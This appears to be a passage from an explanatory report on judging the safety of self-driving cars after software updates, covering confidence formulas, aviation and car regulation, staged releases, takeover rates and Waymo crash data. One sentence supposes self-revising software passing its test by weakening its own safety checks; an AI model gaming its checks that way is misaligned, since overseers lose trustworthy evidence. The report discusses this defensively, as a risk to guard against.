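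*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) argues that test miles support a claim about reliability only if the software stays the same. It adds that reusing miles from earlier versions is probably infeasible for machine-learning components because nobody can explain their behaviour well enough, so testers would have to start counting again after every update.

In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) worked out when an assessor can give partial credit instead. The assessor starts with θ, the confidence before road testing that the old version met a very demanding goal, such as being 100 times safer than human drivers, and φ, the confidence that the new version is no worse than the old one. The method then finds the lowest confidence in the new version consistent with both.

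Let p be the human death rate, and suppose the old version has driven a miles and the new one b miles, all without a death. The lowest confidence that the new version is at least as safe as human drivers is then approximately

(θ + φ − 1) / [(θ + φ − 1) + (1 − θ)e^(−p(a + b)) + (1 − φ)e^(−pb)]

The term with 1 − θ covers the possibility that both versions are dangerous, which becomes less likely as either one is driven without a death. The term with 1 − φ covers the possibility that the old version was safe and the update made it dangerous. This term contains only b, so driving with the old software does not reduce it.

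With θ at 90%, Zhao and colleagues found that the old version needs 69 million death-free miles to reach 95% confidence. That is a quarter of RAND's figure, because the assessor already had good reasons to trust the car. The table shows what the new version then needs. The middle column comes from the formula above.

| Confidence that the update is no worse | Confidence in the new version before it has driven | Further death-free miles needed for 95% |
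|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | None |
| 99% | 94% | About 19 million |
| 80% | 74% | About 170 million |

At 80%, the new version needs more miles than the old one did starting from zero, because the assessor's 90% confidence was in the old version and carries over only as far as the assessor trusts the update. Someone with direct evidence about the new version could use that instead.

The result therefore depends almost entirely on φ, and a value of 99% is hard to justify. If a company has released 30 comparable updates and none made its cars more dangerous, then by the 3/N rule up to about 10% of such updates could still be harmful. The company would need about 300 harmless updates to lower that limit to 1%. Harmful updates do get released, as when Waymo's August 2025 update led its cars to pass stopped school buses.

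Simulation and regression tests can raise φ. An unchanged runtime monitor can too, if it prevents most crashes whichever policy is driving. But a new policy makes different mistakes, which the monitor may handle less well, so engineers can't assume its past success rate still applies.

Even a milder change sharply reduces the value of old evidence. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a car that moves from winter to summer driving in one city with its software unchanged. In its example, which assumes 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous than winter, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios provide about as much evidence as 120 summer ones. The paper leaves software updates to future work.

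### Frozen software and software that keeps learning

The production cars that Ren and colleagues studied use frozen software. Every car has the same network, so the whole fleet's miles count towards a single test of that network.

A car that kept learning on the road would soon have a different policy from every other car and from its own a month earlier. If it drove 12,000 miles in a year without a failure, the 3/N rule would support a claim of at most one failure per 4,000 miles. Even that claim would describe the average failure rate of policies the car had since replaced.

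A car that learned while in use would adapt sooner, but Macher and colleagues wrote in 2021 that no common solution was in sight for making such systems dependable, and the later sources on updates still treat this as an open problem. A sensible compromise is to let the car learn only things like comfort settings, within limits that engineers have already checked, and to retrain the rest at the developer's office.

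If the software can also revise its own safety checks, an update could pass its test by making the test easier. To prevent this, *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) recommends setting the criteria for accepting a revised checker before testing it, and preventing the new checker from changing them.

### What aviation regulators accept

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) grades software and hardware items by how serious a failure would be, with level A for catastrophic failures and level B for hazardous ones. In its March 2024 guidance, EASA says it will at first accept supervised learning, which trains on labelled examples, only in items below those two levels. For unsupervised learning, which uses no labels, the limit is level D, where a failure would have minor effects.

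Imitation learning is a form of supervised learning because the pilot's action serves as the label. A system trained on pilots' corrections could therefore qualify for a less critical job, such as advising the crew, but not for operating an airliner's flight controls, where a failure could be catastrophic.

The 2024 guidance left reinforcement learning for later. EASA (2026) added it in June in a draft called Proposed Issue 03, which also covers automation that operates without a person present. EASA accepted comments on the draft until 12 August. According to the blog post *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), the draft lets developers gather evidence from "shadow operations", in which the software runs on real flights without controlling them. It would also lower the required assurance level by one step for a system that clearly makes flying safer overall, unless a failure could be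 catastrophic.

None of this is binding yet. In November 2025, EASA also proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI (NPA 2025-07) that could later become part of the rules. In a September 2026 summary for other regulators, EASA (2026) listed control of software versions and monitoring after release among the things a developer has to provide. It added that a human "in the loop" is not enough unless that person has a workable role, with training and a way to override the system.

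In its 2024 roadmap for AI safety, the American aviation regulator, the FAA, separates "learned" AI, which no longer changes, from "learning" AI, which changes in use. It proposes to start with low-risk uses under existing approval methods. A policy that engineers retrain on pilots' feedback and then freeze is learned AI, but they have to justify the change each time they retrain it.

Both regulators have taken part in work on a joint standard for machine learning, which SAE calls ARP6983 and the European standards body EUROCAE calls ED-324. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft until mid-September 2025. SAE and EUROCAE's committee slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave a publication target of June 2026. Publication was probably delayed, since a helicopter paper from August 2026, *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator*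 (2026), still cites the consultation draft.

*Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025) predicts that EASA will recognise the standard as an acceptable way to comply with its future rules. The standard describes development as a W, or two Vs side by side. In the first V, engineers design and validate the model. In the second, they put it on the aircraft's hardware and verify it there. If they retrained the model on new pilot feedback, they would have to return to the first V.

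### Rules and standards for cars

In countries that apply UN Regulation 156, including EU members, a carmaker must have an approved process for managing software updates. It must check whether each update affects a function that regulators have approved and, if so, get the approval extended before release. The United States has no equivalent step. Carmakers there certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA can order a recall if an update turns out to be unsafe.

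The main car-safety standard, ISO 26262, deals with malfunctions such as a failed sensor. A network that drives past flashing lights because it never learned what they mean isn't malfunctioning in that sense. Macher and colleagues point out that ISO 26262 doesn't adequately cover such performance limits and a companion standard on the "safety of the intended functionality" does more to address them.

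ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends this approach to AI. It covers training data, testing and measures during operation, so feedback from the road can be used both to find situations missing from the training data and to identify wrong assumptions behind the original approval.

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous vehicles, calls for a safety case, which is a structured argument backed by evidence. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues note that the standard explicitly encourages evidence from operation. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) argues that a safety case must also show that the product will stay safe over future releases. It recommends safety performance indicators, which measure whether a claim in the argument still holds.

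For example, a company might claim that its cars stay stopped while a school bus is loading, with a limit of one illegal pass in 100,000 encounters. If the cars exceed that limit, the claim has failed even if nobody has been hurt, and the company has to correct the software or restrict where the cars drive. This is a good use of feedback because the company doesn't wait for a crash to act. However, UL 4600 sets no numerical threshold, so a lenient limit can make a poor system look acceptable unless an independent reviewer challenges it.

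### Stopping an update from making things worse

Regression tests rerun situations that earlier versions handled correctly. If the new policy fails one, the developer can keep the old policy, as the bus researchers did. A pass shows only that the policy handled the simulator's version of that situation. Passing all 1,000 scenes in a random sample of difficult driving would put the failure rate there below about 0.3%, but developers usually collect scenes from known failures and may also have trained on them. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* adds that the tests should be rerun after hardware changes, because going back to the old software doesn't undo the effect of a new part.

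Developers can also run new software without giving it control. The new policy receives live sensor data and plans a path, while the old policy or a person drives. This puts nobody at risk and covers a lot of real traffic. But the new policy never encounters the situations its own mistakes would cause, so the test has the same weakness that Ross and colleagues found in plain copying. It can show that the policy makes good individual decisions in situations another driver created, but not that it would drive safely for a whole journey.

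In a staged release, a few cars get the update first. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a method by Bishop and colleagues that bases each stage on a cautious estimate of the chance of driving a set distance without a failure. The fleet drives little while that estimate is low and drives more as safe miles accumulate.

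Releasing an update to a small part of the fleet first limits how many people a bad update can harm, but it finds only frequent faults quickly. Suppose an update causes one crash per million miles, and the company gives it to 1% of a fleet that drives two million miles a week. After four weeks, the updated cars have driven 80,000 miles, and the chance that the fault has caused a crash is only about 8%. Full release would then cause about two crashes a week. A fault that appears every 5,000 miles would almost certainly show up in the first week.

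Confidence-aware learning makes caution part of the policy. The 2023 paper *Continuous improvement of self-driving cars using dynamic confidence-aware reinforcement learning* describes a car that starts with a default policy and uses a learned action only if that action's worst-case estimated value is higher than the default's. Suppose the default action has a value of 8, and the learned action has an estimated value of 10, give or take 4. The worst case is 6, so the car keeps the default. If more data narrows the margin to 1, the worst case becomes 9 and the car can use the learned action.

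The paper reports that more training always maintained or improved performance, and that the car matched or beat its default policy at every stage. This is a much stronger aim than improving on average. The researchers tested the method in simulation and on an experimental vehicle, which they demonstrated at the 2022 Beijing Winter Olympics.

But the guarantee applies only to the reward, so it doesn't cover dangers that engineers left out of the reward. The worst-case estimate also has to be right in situations with little data, where it is hardest to make. A policy that is never worse than the default can still be dangerous if the default is dangerous. The more recent *World Engine* penalizes a policy for moving too far from the original, which is a looser restraint and provides no such guarantee.

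A mathematical proof of safety covers every situation that its model describes, including ones nobody has tested. It doesn't cover a pedestrian whom the sensors miss, unless the model allows for that. *Who Improves the Robot?* describes work by Fulton and Platzer (2019), who revised a system's model of the world, its control logic and the accompanying proofs together, then discarded models that turned out to be inconsistent during operation.

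### Why takeover rates are weak evidence

Companies could avoid waiting for rare crashes by tracking takeovers, which are much more common. Zhao and colleagues fitted statistical models to 51 months of Waymo's published takeover data and found that the models were useful for forecasting later takeovers. They recommend using such forecasts to plan tests, but not to decide whether a car is safe.

The takeover rate is an unreliable measure of safety, partly because needless takeovers raise it and inattentive supervisors lower it, however the software performs. Judging companies by this rate makes the problem worse, because it gives them a reason to discourage interventions instead of preventing crashes.

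A trend also contains no information about the latest update. If ten updates each reduced takeovers and the eleventh, now on the road, introduced a serious fault, the forecast would still predict improvement until failures began to appear.

*Who Improves the Robot?* warns that a policy can look safe when a person was helping it, if the data leave out interventions. A journey without a crash is evidence of the policy's own safety only if nobody took over.

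Replaying takeovers in a simulator, as the bus developers did, is more informative than counting them, but it still can't include dangers the driver didn't notice.

### The crash records of driverless fleets

Crash records from driverless cars are better evidence about safety because no supervisor is aboard. When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's test cars had driven only about 1.3 million miles and had been in 11 crashes. Researchers thought the cars might have fewer minor crashes than human drivers, but couldn't draw conclusions about injuries or deaths.

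The evidence is now much stronger. Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo (2025) compared crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, with estimates for human drivers in the same areas. They found 85% fewer crashes involving suspected serious injury or worse, with a plausible range of 39% to 99%. Waymo's later figures, covering 127 million miles up to September 2025, show a reduction of about 90%. Waymo produced both comparisons, but even a 39% reduction would be a substantial improvement.

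These figures don't show whether the cars have a lower death rate than human drivers. Even if no one had died in any crash involving the cars, 127 million miles would give an upper limit of about 2.4 deaths per 100 million miles, twice the human rate. The figures also combine many software versions, so a recent update could have made the cars more dangerous without much effect on the total. And they leave out dangerous behaviour that doesn't cause a crash, such as illegally passing a school bus.

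The comparisons also cannot show how much human feedback contributed to Waymo's low crash rate. Its cars differ from human drivers in many other ways, such as using laser sensors and detailed maps, operating only in restricted areas, and not being impaired by tiredness or alcohol. Over the same period, the company also changed its vehicles, its simulations and the cities it served.

To isolate the effect of human feedback, a company would have to train two policies that differed only in whether they used it, then assign them at random to similar cars on the same roads. Suppose the version without feedback has one injury crash per million miles, and feedback reduces that by 20%. Each version would have to drive about 350 million miles to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Simulation could make the comparison much cheaper, but the result would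 depend on how well the simulator reproduces real crashes.
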